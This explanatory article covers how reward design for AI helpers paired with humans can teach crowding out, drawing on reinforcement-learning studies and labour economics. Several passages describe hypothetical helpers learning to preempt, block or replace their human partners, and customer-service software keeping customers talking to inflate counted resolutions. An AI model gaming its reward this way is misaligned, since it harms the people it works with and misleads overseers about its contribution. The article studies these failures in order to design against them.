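# Individual credit for AI helpers and the crowding out of human partners

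## How an AI helper in a team can be rewarded

A helper is an AI agent that works with a person on a common task, such as playing on the same side in a game, steering the same machine or solving a problem in conversation. Designers can train a helper with a reward, a number that scores what happened after it acted. They can base the reward on the team's result, or try to measure the helper's own contribution and reward that. Measuring the contribution can speed up training, but some measures reward a helper for acting before the human can, getting in the human's way or taking over the human's role, even when the team does worse. Work on the problem comes mainly from multi-agent reinforcement learning, where most teams consist only of AI agents, and from experiments with people. Economists have studied the related question of how to pay the members of a human team.

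Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, illustrate the choice with a task in which a human and an agent must get a coin. They stand on either side of an obstacle that only the agent can move. The agent can push the obstacle to the human's side, walk through and pick up the coin itself, or pull the obstacle to its own side so that the human gets the coin. The task reward is +1 either way. Gao and colleagues also score the human's experience, which is 0 if the agent takes the coin and +1 if the human does.

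An agent that earns only the task reward has no reason to pull rather than push, so which it learns will depend on chance during training. With the same abilities, it will learn to push if the designers reward it for each coin it picks up, and to pull if they add the human's experience to its reward.

### Reinforcement learning with a partner

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes something of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, and training adjusts it over many attempts to increase the total reward. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (Wang, Damani and colleagues, 2022) summarises the standard formulation, in which the agent maximises its expected return. The return is the sum of the agent's rewards, with later rewards usually counting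 for somewhat less than early ones. The designer's intentions affect training only through the reward, so a cleaning robot rewarded for dirt collected can score very well by spilling dirt and collecting it again.

With two players, both players' actions affect what happens next. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls such a problem cooperative when all the agents share a single reward. A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one policy for each player, and the best joint policy has the highest expected return. V(a, h) is the team's average result when the helper follows policy a and the human follows policy h. Designers can train both policies when both players are AI agents, but they control only a when the helper's partner is human. The person chooses h, and may choose differently once the helper's behaviour changes. Gao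 and colleagues, like many others, hold the human's policy fixed while the agent trains.

Much of the research uses a simplified version of the cooking video game Overcooked. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. In the version that *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) describes, both players earn 1.0 for each delivered dish, whoever carried it. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), 23 people each played 20 rounds with the same trained AI partner. Over the rounds, the humans delivered a larger share of the dishes, apparently because they liked delivering more than fetching onions, but the pair's total did not change measurably. Anyone who judged the players by their own deliveries would have concluded that the human was improving and the AI partner getting worse. The study was a software demonstration with few participants,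 but even a small sample is enough to show that individual delivery counts are a poor guide to how the team is doing.

### Why designers want individual credit

Rewarding every member for the team's result makes sense if that result is what matters, but a single team score gives little information about one agent's action. Working out how much each agent or action contributed is the problem of credit assignment. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, points out that the same shared reward can follow an action that was useful, redundant, ineffective or harmful. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of language models in which a "Thinker" writes out some reasoning and a "Solver" gives the final answer to a mathematics problem. In some pairings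 the Solver did better alone than with the Thinker's notes. When such a pair still gets an answer right, a shared reward reinforces the notes along with the answer.

Averaging the team's score over many attempts helps, because a harmful action lowers the average, but larger teams need more attempts. Le and Ta (2026) describe this as a dilemma in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*. A reward that adds up everyone's results secures cooperation but gets noisier as the number of agents grows. Separate rewards make learning faster, but each agent then ignores how its actions affect the others. One helper and one human make a small team, so this noise is less of a problem for them than for a fleet of robots. But people play unevenly, and practice rounds with them are expensive, so slow learning is still a problem.

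Better credit can produce large gains. Moghaddasi trained eight simulated firefighting agents, a mix of hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, with the same learning algorithm under different rewards, and measured how much of the map burned. The burn score was 26.6% when the agents shared one reward. It fell to 24.7% when each agent was rewarded for treating ground on or next to the fire, and to 20.9% when each was rewarded for the burning that its own action prevented. This last reward did best in all eight matched comparisons. Li and colleagues found smaller gains on their main test, where crediting the Thinker with the improvement it made raised accuracy by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for four models under one training algorithm. On a smaller test, one of those models dropped from 57.5% to 45%. Neither experiment involved a human partner, so the results don't show how a person would have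 fared beside the better-credited agents.

Individual credit can also do more harm than a shared reward if it misses some of the useful work. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, used a version of Overcooked with two simulated chefs on opposite sides of a counter, where one must pass ingredients to the other. Delivering a correct soup is worth 20 points. Because that reward comes rarely at first, designers add small bonuses for steps along the way, such as 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot. When the two chefs split these bonuses equally, they averaged 65.6 points a round. When each bonus went only to the chef who performed the step, they averaged 0.4, even though the same play earned the same total in bonuses either way. With an improved set of bonuses, individual credit again reduced the average to 0.4, and useful ingredient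 placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 a round. Urgun and Gungor attribute this to the chef who supplies the ingredients earning nothing for doing so and stopping.

In that kitchen, neither chef can make soup alone, so when credit is assigned badly, they fail to cooperate at all. But in many tasks that people share with AI, one member could finish alone. A reward that ignores the partner's contribution can then lead the helper to do the partner's part as well.

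### Three kinds of reward

A joint-outcome reward, or shared team reward, depends only on how well the team did and is the same for every member. For example, both chefs earn 1.0 for a delivered dish. Training under this reward searches for the helper policy a that maximizes V(a, h).

A local reward credits an agent for what it did itself, such as the tasks it completed, regardless of what the others would have done. In Moghaddasi's fire example, the local reward counts the burning or threatened patches that an agent treats. If two agents treat the same patch, both are rewarded, though the second treatment may save nothing. Wang and colleagues give the example of traffic lights, where the controller at each junction is rewarded for keeping its own queue short, while the city judges the whole system by average travel time. A controller can shorten its queue by sending cars on to the queue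 at the next junction.

The marginal contribution of an agent is the team's result minus what the result would have been if the agent were absent or inactive. For a helper, that is V(a, h) minus the value of the same task without the helper. The subtracted result is called the baseline, and a marginal contribution used as an agent's reward is called a difference reward. Li and colleagues get their baseline by asking the Solver to answer without the Thinker's notes. Moghaddasi gets one by replaying a moment of the simulated fire with the same random events but without one agent's treatment, so an agent that only repeats a teammate's work earns nothing. Designers can't replay a person this way, so they have to estimate what a human partner would have done without the helper, and a person who has no helper may act quite differently from one who is standing back to let the helper work.

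In the coin scenario, a joint-outcome reward gives the agent 1 whether it pushes or pulls. A marginal-contribution reward does the same if nobody can reach the coin while the obstacle stays in place. A local reward for coins picked up gives 1 for pushing and 0 for pulling. Only this reward distinguishes the two actions, and it favours pushing, which leaves the human with nothing.

Designers often mix these kinds of reward. In one set-up in *Stronger-MAS* (2025), a team of language-model agents earns a reward when the task succeeds, and each agent also earns a local reward for writing its commands in a valid format. The local reward looks harmless because writing a valid command takes nothing away from anybody else. The risk begins when the helper earns a reward for something the human could also have done.

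### Preempting, blocking and replacing

Crowding out means the helper displaces useful human action. It takes three forms, which differ in how long the effect lasts and whether the human could still have acted.

Preempting is doing first what the human would have done. If a flatmate reaches the door before the person who got up to answer it, the door still gets opened. Gao and colleagues show a case from Honor of Kings, a five-a-side online battle game, in which a human player went after a monster that yields resources. An AI teammate that had been rewarded only for winning in training competed for the monster and took it. Whether this matters depends on what the person was playing for. When Gao and colleagues asked 30 experienced players to vote for their main goals in the game, a high personal score got more votes than winning.

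Blocking means making the human's action impossible or useless, as when a guest stands in front of the stove while the host is trying to cook. People who play with AI agents encounter it often enough that researchers routinely ask about it. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played Overcooked with six kinds of AI partner and, after each round, rated the statement "The agent frequently got in my way". A high rating does not show that the reward was at fault, because two chefs in a narrow kitchen will sometimes collide however they were trained. Under a shared reward, a clumsy agent loses points for these collisions along with its partner. Blocking is more worrying when the helper's own reward goes up as the human does worse.

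Replacing a person means taking over their role for good. In many couples one partner does all the driving, and after some years the other no longer feels able to drive. Preempting an action takes away one chance to act, while replacing someone in a role can also leave them unable to take it up again. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems erodes the capacities people need to oversee them. Theirs is a position paper and reports no new measurement of this effect. Training in short games could hardly detect such a loss. A round in the Overcooked study with 73 people lasted 200 time steps, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill.

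### A numerical example

Suppose a person can do a task alone, and a helper moves first and can wait, assist or take over. If the helper waits, the person does the whole task, and the result is worth 9 on average. If it assists, by fetching material or checking for mistakes, the person still does the main part, and the result is worth 10. If it takes over, the person sees that the helper is doing the task and doesn't work on it, and the helper's work alone is worth 8.

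| The helper's choice | What the human does | Team's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | The whole task | 9 |
| Assists | The main part | 10 |
| Takes over | Stands down | 8 |

The 9 is the human's solo value, the result the person would achieve without the helper. The numbers are invented, but the situation is common. The helper is competent, the human is slightly better, and together they do better than either would alone. Under a joint-outcome reward, the helper earns 10 for assisting, 9 for waiting while the person works alone, and 8 for taking over. If training works as it should, the helper learns to assist.

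A helper that takes over lowers the result by 1, but this is easy to miss. The helper produces work worth 8, and a manager who sees only that work would think it very useful.

### When taking over is the right choice

If the helper is better at the task, so that its work alone is worth 12 instead of 8, and the other numbers stay the same, the joint outcome is better when the helper takes over. A helper that kept assisting for the sake of good teamwork would lose the team 2 points each time. If people care only about the result, there is nothing wrong with the human standing down in this case.

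Such cases seem to be common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern in 420 mostly newer papers on generative AI. Combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, combinations did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, so the average task in that set would have been better left to one of them.

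The effect of combining a human and an AI depends on which is stronger, though the evidence on this has shifted. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 results, combining the two gained 0.46 standard deviations where the human was stronger and lost 0.54 against the AI alone where the AI was stronger. The numerical example is of the first kind, with a human at 9, a helper at 8 and the pair at 10. In the 2026 data, however, combinations beat humans alone by a wide margin only where the AI was stronger, so a gain from assisting a stronger human is less certain than the 2024 figure suggests. The 2026 analysis also found better results where the human and the AI divided the work, but it cannot show whether the division was the cause. These findings don't show what a particular reward teaches a helper, but they do mean that a rule against ever taking over would be a mistake.

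The 2026 estimates do not establish what happens to learning or to the skills people keep, and a reward for task results also leaves these out. Suppose the task result is worth 10.5 if the helper takes over and 10 if it assists, but taking over deprives the person of practice they would value at 1. Counting that loss, taking over is worth 9.5, less than assisting. A joint-outcome reward would still teach the helper to take over, because the outcome does not include the lost practice.

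Designers can make the reward account for some of the burden on the user. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a language-model assistant whose reward is task performance minus a penalty for the user's effort, measured by the number of turns in the conversation and the length of the messages. It notes that the reward could in principle also cover time or personal experience. The choice of penalty matters because a penalty on turns saves the user work but also increases the reward for finishing without them, which would not help a person who wanted the practice.

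Crowding out is a problem when it lowers the team's result or when the human loses something that the reward doesn't measure. Taking over at 8 lowers the team's result. When the agent pushes the obstacle aside and takes the coin, the team still gets its +1, so the only problem is the human's unmeasured loss.

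## Paying the helper for what it does itself

A local reward is easy to calculate because the designer needs only a record of what the helper did, not an estimate of how the task would have gone without it. But the record leaves out what the human would have done, so the helper can earn a reward for crowding the human out.

In the numerical example, suppose the helper's reward is the value of each task it completes. If it waits or assists, the person completes the task and the helper gets 0. If it takes over, it gets 8, so it will learn to take over, although the team would get 9 if it waited and 10 if it assisted.

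This can happen even if the helper is far worse at the task than the human. If its work alone were worth 2, it would still earn 2 for taking over and nothing for assisting, and the team's result would drop from 10 to 2. If its work were worth 12, the helper would correctly choose to take over, but only by luck, because its reward doesn't depend on how its work compares with the human's.

Designers could also reward the helper for assisting. The bonus would have to exceed 8 to make assisting more rewarding than taking over, although the assistance adds only 1 to the result. The helper would then also earn the bonus for unwanted assistance, such as a suggestion that confuses the person and lowers the result from 9 to 7.

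Urgun and Gungor found a bonus of this kind going wrong in Overcooked, with AI agents playing both chefs. The game's built-in rewards give 5 points to the chef who picks up a cooked soup, even if nobody ordered it, but only soups with three onions earned anything for the team. In 150 test rounds, chefs trained with these rewards delivered 407 soups, 386 of them with a single onion, and none counted.

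### A race for the task

So far we have assumed that the person leaves the task to the helper as soon as the helper moves. But often both set off towards the task, and whoever gets there first does it. If each gets there first half the time, the team averages 8.5, because the result is worth 9 when the human does the task and 8 when the helper does. The helper earns 8 half the time, so it averages 4.

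The helper can earn more by making sure the human never gets to the task first. It might stand in the kitchen doorway, or lock a document they both need to edit. It then does the task every time and earns 8, while the team's average falls to 8.

| The helper's choice | Team's average result | Helper's local reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 9 | 0 |
| Assists | 10 | 0 |
| Races the human to the task | 8.5 | 4 |
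| Blocks the human, then does the task | 8 | 8 |

More generally, let p be the chance that the human wins the race. If the helper races, it earns 8(1 − p) on average and the team gets 8 + p. Blocking raises the helper's reward by 8p and lowers the team's result by p, so the helper gains eight times what the team loses. To deter blocking, a penalty has to exceed the helper's gain. When p is one half, the penalty must be more than 4, even though the team loses only half a point. The gain also grows with p, so the helper has more reason to block a quick human than a slow one.

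The numbers are invented. The helper can learn to block only if the task allows it and the helper happens to try it during training. Designers can sometimes remove the option without changing the reward. For example, if a person can reserve a task by clicking on it, and the helper cannot cancel the reservation, the helper gains less by blocking.

### Who did it and what difference it made

It may seem fair to credit the helper for a task it completed, even if the human was about to do it. Philosophers of causation call cases like this preemption, a standard puzzle in their field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins, A and B, who both aim at a dictator. A fires and kills the dictator. B sees A pull the trigger and doesn't shoot, but would have if A hadn't.

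Under the but-for test, a common way to identify causes, an action is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*). A plainly killed the dictator, but A's shot fails this test because B would have killed the dictator anyway.

The philosopher David Lewis tried to explain why by breaking the event into steps. The bullet was in the air because A took aim. By then B had decided not to shoot, so the death did depend on the bullet. These two steps form a chain from A to the death, and no such chain leads from B. On this account A is the cause even though somebody else would have done the same.

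A local reward gives credit in the same way, so the flatmate who got to the door first gets credit for opening it. Marginal contribution is closer to the but-for test, except that it measures an amount. By this measure, the flatmate contributed nothing, because the door would have been opened anyway. In the numerical example, where the person alone would have achieved 9, the helper's marginal contribution is 0 for waiting, 1 for assisting and −1 for taking over. This ranks the choices in the same order as the team's result.

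Both ways of giving credit have their uses. A court trying A for murder should not care that B was ready to shoot. A training reward, however, determines which actions the helper will repeat. If the helper earns credit for tasks that the human was about to do, it will do more of them, and the team gains nothing.

The comparison also has to start before the human reacts to the helper, or it will miss preemption. Lewis's explanation works because B has already stood down by the time the bullet is in the air. If a designer starts the comparison equally late, after the human has stood down for the helper, nobody else is doing the task and the helper seems to have contributed all 8.

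More elaborate tests can also give undeserved credit. Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss a case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin sees this and then adds poison. The person survives, and a widely used formal definition counts the antidote as a cause of the survival, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without it.

Something similar could happen with a helper that checks a person's work. If the person stops checking because the helper does, more errors will reach the helper, and it will earn credit for catching some that the person would have caught alone. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their own definition, which accounts for how each agent reacts to the others, on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game. The largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on how they calculated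 responsibility. They wanted to assign responsibility after the fact and did not train agents on the results.

### Individual pay in human teams

The economist Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, analysed workplaces that pay people according to how they compare with their colleagues, for example by promoting the best performer. A worker can win such a contest by working harder or by making a rival do worse. Lazear's definition of sabotage, quoted in Amegashie's *Sabotage in Contests* (2013), covers any costly action by one worker that reduces another's output. Narrowing the pay gap between winners and losers reduces sabotage but also reduces the effort people put into their own work. Lazear concluded that some narrowing is still efficient.

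A local reward doesn't always create competition. Someone paid a fixed amount per typed page gains nothing when a colleague types less. In the race, however, there is only one task, and the helper can earn the reward only if the human doesn't do that task. Although the helper is rewarded only for its own work, it has a reason to hold the human back, just as a worker competing for a promotion has a reason to hold back a rival.

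Two results from contest theory suggest that sabotage is more attractive when one helper is paired with one human. Amegashie describes a model by Konrad in which sabotage becomes less attractive as the number of contestants grows, because weakening one rival helps all the others too. In a pair, the helper keeps the whole benefit. In models by Chen and by Münster, contestants direct most of their sabotage at the most able rival. This fits the race, where the helper gains more from blocking a human who often gets there first.

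Itoh (1991), in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, uses a simple formula to show how pay affects helping. Two workers, A and B, can both put effort into two tasks, whose results are x₁ and x₂. A's pay is

α₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

where α₀ is a fixed salary and the other two α's set how much A earns from each result. Suppose task 1 is mainly A's and task 2 is mainly B's. If α₂ is zero, A's pay depends only on A's own task, as under a local reward, and time spent helping B earns nothing. If α₂ is negative, A earns more when B does badly. A has a financial reason to help only if α₂ is positive.

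Employers may still have a good reason to make α₂ negative. If two salespeople work in the same area, a good year for the area raises both their sales, so subtracting one person's sales from the other's gives a better idea of how hard each worked. In Itoh's model, the employer should encourage helping only if luck affects the two tasks differently enough, partly because workers want higher pay for bearing risk. An AI helper doesn't need compensation for risk, so this argument for comparing it with the human is weaker, although luck still makes its reward noisier and its training slower.

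*Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations* (Itoh, 1991) found that the employer does best with either a clear division of labour or a substantial amount of teamwork, rather than a small amount of help. If the same held for AI helpers, designers could either give the helper tasks that the human wouldn't do, so that the two don't race to do the same work, or base its reward largely on the joint result. This is only an analogy, because Itoh's workers dislike effort, and a helper has no such aversion unless its designers add one.

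Both of Itoh's papers are theoretical. Drago and Garvey (1998), in *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, compared a similar theory with a survey of Australian workers. Their 1993 draft gives the model in detail. Each worker divides effort between their own work and helping a colleague, and the amount of help they choose to give is

h = g/(1 + Δ) − iΔ/(1 − Δ²) − p(1 + Δ − s)/(1 − Δ²)

Here g is the share of the group's output that the worker receives, i is a piece rate, or pay for the worker's own output, and p is the prize for winning a promotion. Δ measures how much helping interferes with the worker's own tasks, and s measures how well the employer can tell who gave the help.

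Suppose Δ is 0.5, s is 0 and g is 1. With no piece rate and no prize, the worker gives 0.67 units of help. A piece rate of 0.5 halves this to 0.33, because helping takes time the worker could spend earning. With a prize of 0.5 instead of the piece rate, the formula gives −0.33, because helping now also improves a rival's chances. Negative help would be sabotage, which the draft sets aside for simplicity.

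The 1988 survey covered 23 workplaces, mostly in manufacturing, and 839 of the 2,066 employees who received it sent back usable answers. To measure helping, Drago and Garvey asked whether fellow workers refused to let others use their tools, equipment or machinery, which avoided having people rate their own helpfulness. They estimated the promotion prize from how much some members of each work group earned above what their experience, schooling, occupation and similar factors would predict.

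People helped less where the prize was larger. The typical chance that a worker reported colleagues never refusing was 51.5% in groups whose members had been in their jobs longer. The draft estimates that raising the expected prize from about $30 to $63 a week would lower this to 47.3%, after allowing for how the prize interacts with other features of the job.

The model also predicts that piece rates reduce helping, but the survey did not support this. In the draft, piece rates were associated with more helping among the longer-serving groups. The published version concludes that neither piece rates nor profit-sharing had much effect. Drago and Garvey suggest that helping can be worthwhile even under a piece rate when people work together for years, because they can return each other's favours. An AI helper trained in separate short rounds cannot benefit if the human returns its favour a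 month later.

Helping co-workers can still lower earnings for people on individual pay. Brown and Heywood (2009), in *Helpless in finance*, surveyed finance employees with individual performance pay and found that those who said they did not help their co-workers earned significantly more. The difference was largest among those with the strongest individual incentives. People whose colleagues helped them also earned more, so the most profitable arrangement was to receive help without giving any. A survey like this can't show that not helping caused the higher pay, but the pattern is what the theory predicts.

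Experiments give better evidence that pay affects sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch's *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011) describes a laboratory contest in which a bigger gap between the winner's and the loser's pay led to more effort and more sabotage. People sabotaged less when the destructive option was called "sabotage", so they were not responding to money alone. Amegashie reports a similar pattern in Spanish football, where players committed more fouls after the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three.

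Sabotage can also lead its victims to put in less effort. Amegashie describes an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues in which people did a clerical task and then rated each other's work. They could improve their own chances by giving rivals unfairly low ratings, and people who expected this worked less hard from the start. If a human partner reacts similarly to a helper that keeps getting in the way, the human will race for the task less often, and the helper will get more of the work without having to block.

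The evidence from human teams is therefore much stronger against contests than against piece rates. Rewarding a helper individually is most dangerous when it competes with the human for the same work. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2010) shows in a theoretical model that paying all team members the same can remove one incentive for sabotage, even if they contribute different amounts. The equivalent for an AI helper is the joint-outcome reward, which has its own problems, including free riding.

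### When some individual reward helps

A purely local reward is an extreme case, and mixing a small individual reward into a fully shared one can improve results. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, tested this with six AI agents in a game called Cleanup. Agents earn 1 point for each apple they pick from an orchard and nothing for cleaning a nearby river, but apples grow only if somebody keeps the river clean. Each agent therefore earns the most by picking apples while others clean.

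Radke and colleagues divided six agents into three teams of two and rewarded each agent with a weighted mix of its own points, its team's average and the overall average. They tested 21 mixes, training the agents eight times with each. Agents rewarded only for their own points did worst. The population earned 33% more when 20% of each agent's reward came from its own points and 80% from the overall average than when all of it came from the overall average.

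The difference came from how the agents divided the work. Under the fully shared reward, four agents usually cleaned and two picked, and each picker collected over 700 apples. The cleaners received a share of these apples and did not learn to pick any themselves. With the 20% individual component, two agents cleaned and four picked about 600 apples each. Rewards shared mainly within the pairs worked almost as well, because two of the three pairs learned to have one member clean while the other picked.

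Even under the fully shared reward, the agents would have earned more by switching to two cleaners and four pickers, but training got stuck before they found this arrangement. A small individual reward got training past that point. The other game that Radke and colleagues tested was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players do better by cooperating but each is tempted not to. In that game, the fully shared reward led to high cooperation, while mostly selfish agents learned not to cooperate.

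The individual reward in Cleanup drew agents into work that nobody else was doing, but in the numerical example it draws the helper into work that the human would do better. Suppose the helper's reward gives a weight w to its own completed work and 1 − w to the team's result. Assisting then earns 10(1 − w). Taking over earns 8 whatever the weight, because the helper's own work and the team's result are then both worth 8. The helper will therefore assist only if w is below 0.2.

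The limit is even lower if the shared part is the average per member, as Radke and colleagues define it. With two members, assisting earns 5(1 − w) and taking over earns 8w + 4(1 − w), so the helper assists only if w is below one ninth. The 20% that worked well in Cleanup would teach this helper to take over. The safe amount of individual reward depends on the task, so the figure for a helper and a human can't be taken from a result with six AI agents picking apples.

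Local rewards are also useful because they arrive often. In Urgun and Gungor's experiments in two Overcooked kitchens, chefs who earned points only for delivered soups were delivering none by the end of training. Chefs who also earned bonuses for intermediate steps learned to cook, but only when the two chefs shared the bonuses.

The same experiments included a foraging game in which two agents had to collect each piece of food together. Rewarding each agent for approaching the food nearest to it almost doubled the average score over training. But at the end of training, these agents scored 0.66 out of 1, compared with 0.70 for agents rewarded only for collecting food, a difference well within the variation between runs. Urgun and Gungor found that agents received this reward even when approaching their own nearest food took them away from the piece both could reach soonest.

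Wang and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in which robots rewarded for reaching their own destinations learn quickly but may do worse as a team. Moghaddasi's simulated firefighters also did somewhat better with a local reward than with a shared one, so a local reward can be worth using when learning would otherwise be very slow. One option is to use local rewards early in training and then reduce them to zero, so that only the team's result counts by the end. This would help only if the later training lasted long enough to undo any habit of taking over.

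### Charging for resolutions and counting shares

Companies face a similar choice when they decide how to pay for an AI product and how to judge it. Some sellers of customer-service AI charge for each enquiry the software resolves without a human agent, which is a local reward for the seller. The buyer doesn't pay for failed attempts, as it would if it paid per message, but a lot depends on what counts as a resolution.

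Suppose the seller earns $1 for each enquiry its software resolves itself, and 100 customers have difficult problems. The software can solve 60 of them, and human staff can solve 90% of whatever reaches them. If the software tries first and promptly hands over the 40 it can't solve, the staff solve 36 of those, so 96 customers get an answer and the seller earns $60. Now suppose the contract treats an enquiry as resolved whenever the customer stops writing. If the software keeps the other 40 customers talking until they give up, the seller earns $100 and only 60 customers get an answer. If the contract counts only solutions that customers confirm, the seller gains nothing by keeping those 40 customers from the staff.

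These numbers are evidence of an incentive, but not of harm. The seller may never act on the incentive, since a buyer who notices unhappy customers can cancel the contract. The price can influence which version of the software the seller releases, but it isn't the reward used in training. Showing harm would require comparing outcomes for customers with similar problems under different contracts, including customers who gave up.

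Buyers can create the same incentive if they judge the software by the share of enquiries that never reach human staff. This share rises when the software gives better answers or when the company hides its phone number.

The share of a company's code written by AI has a similar weakness. If AI writes 600 lines and people write 400, the AI's share is 60%. If people then write only 150 lines and the AI still writes 600, its share rises to 80%, although the total has fallen from 1,000 lines to 750. The share doesn't show whether the fall is harmless because people have moved on to reviewing code or deciding what to build, or whether useful work is no longer getting done.

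Using the AI's share of the work as a target is closer to Lazear's contest than to a piece rate, because a share compares the AI's work with the human's. Under a piece rate, the AI gains from blocking the human only if it then gets to do the human's work, whereas a share target lets it gain whenever the human does less, even if nobody does the work instead.

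## Paying for marginal contribution when the human reacts to the helper

The size of a difference reward depends on when the comparison starts. As we saw, the helper earns −1 for taking over if the designer asks what the person would have done without it, but 8 if the comparison starts after the person has stood down. The two calculations agree when nobody reacts to the helper, but people usually do react.

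### Two requirements for an individual reward

Difference rewards come from NASA research in the late 1990s on large systems of learning agents, such as constellations of satellites or the routers in a communication network. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked which individual rewards would lead to a good result for the whole system if each agent pursued only its own reward. They pointed out that the designer of such a system chooses the agents' entire reward, while a regulator can only add incentives to what people already want.

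One requirement is that the reward should be factored, meaning that when an agent changes its own behaviour, its reward rises if and only if the team's result does. Let z describe what everybody does, G(z) the team's result and g(z) one agent's reward. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system factored if, for every agent,

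g(z) ≥ g(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′)

for any z and z′ that start out differing only in that agent. Both histories then run their course, so the comparison includes whatever the others do in response.

The other requirement is learnability, which is how strongly an agent's reward depends on its own actions compared with everyone else's. A shared team reward is always factored, because g and G are the same, but in a large team it is too noisy to learn from well. Tumer and Wolpert observe in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that the two requirements usually conflict, because a reward that accounts for every side effect on other agents is complicated and hard to learn from.

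They subtract from the team's result a term that depends only on what the other agents do. The agent's own move doesn't change this term, so the reward stays factored, and subtracting the term can cancel much of the variation that the others cause. One such term is the team's result with the agent's move replaced by a default, such as doing nothing. The researchers named the resulting reward "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Subtracting instead the average result over all the moves the agent might have made gives what they called "aristocrat utility".

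Wolpert and colleagues tested the idea on a version of the El Farol bar problem. Every week, each of 168 agents chose one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night was best with six agents and got worse as more came. When all nights counted equally, agents with a shared team reward took 6,500 weeks to settle on the best arrangement, more than 30 times as long as agents with a difference reward. In a third group, the agents who attended a night split its value equally, and the group's results got worse over time. After 2,000 weeks, a typical run scored 13.05 with difference rewards, 6.01 with the team reward and 3.25 with equal shares.

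The best arrangement sent six agents to each of six nights and packed the other 132 into the seventh. An agent paid an equal share of its own night's value would earn very little on the packed night, so the agents spread out evenly and overcrowded the bar every night. The shares always added up to the team's total, so dividing a result fairly does not stop agents from working against each other.

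### When the baseline moves with the helper's action

In the bar problem, each agent has only a small effect on any other. A single human working beside a helper may change everything they do because of it. Let a be the helper's action, h(a) the human's response and G(a, h(a)) the team's result. The helper's credit is

D(a) = G(a, h(a)) − B

where B is the baseline. If B is the same for two actions a and a′, it cancels when we compare them:

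D(a) − D(a′) = G(a, h(a)) − G(a′, h(a′))

The difference reward then ranks the helper's actions in the same order as the team's result does, even if B is wrong. If the designer puts the person's solo value at 5 instead of 9, the helper earns 4 for waiting, 5 for assisting and 3 for taking over, so it still learns to assist. The error would matter to a manager deciding whether to have a helper at all, because a helper that always took over would seem to contribute 3 when it actually lowered the team's result by 1.

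If the baseline does vary with the helper's action, it no longer cancels:

D(a) − D(a′) = [G(a, h(a)) − G(a′, h(a′))] − [B(a) − B(a′)]

The helper can now earn more either by improving the result or by lowering the baseline.

The designer gets a baseline of this kind by holding the human's observed behaviour fixed. The designer takes the record of what happened, replaces the helper's action with doing nothing, and works out what the result would have been if the human had still done h(a). Suppose the part of the task the human does when the helper assists would be worth 9 without that assistance.

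| The helper's choice | Team's result | Credit if the human's behaviour is held fixed | Credit if the human may respond to the helper's absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 9 | 9 − 9 = 0 | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Assists | 10 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| Takes over | 8 | 8 − 0 = 8 | 8 − 9 = −1 |

In the first calculation, the baseline falls to 0 when the helper takes over, because the person has stopped working. In the second, the baseline is 9 whatever the helper chooses, and the helper learns to assist.

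The usual argument for difference rewards does not cover the first calculation. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) state this argument in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*: any action that improves an agent's difference reward also improves the team's reward, because the subtracted term does not depend on that agent's action. This is right if everybody moves at once, since nobody can then respond to anyone else's move. If the human moves second, the subtracted term contains h(a) and so depends on a.

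Splitting the task into steps at which the helper and the person act simultaneously does not remove the problem. Suppose the helper claims the task at step 1, the person sees the claim and decides not to do it, and the helper does it at step 2. If the designer calculates a separate difference reward at each step, with doing nothing as the default, the helper receives 0 at step 1 and 8 at step 2. Each calculation is correct for its own step, but neither subtracts the value of the work the person would have done.

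A designer can avoid this by fixing the baseline before the helper acts, for instance by having the person do similar tasks alone and averaging the results. Even if the average is out of date or a little off, the helper will still rank its actions correctly as long as they can't change the average.

### Leaving out everything the helper influences

Wolpert and colleagues allowed for influence over others in their original theory. They define an agent's effect set as every part of the system's history that would change if the agent started out differently, including its own and other agents' later behaviour. To get the baseline, they set everything in the effect set to a fixed null value and calculate the team's result from what is left. The agent cannot affect what is left, so the baseline cannot vary with its action. They prove that a team is factored if every agent earns a difference reward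 with this baseline.

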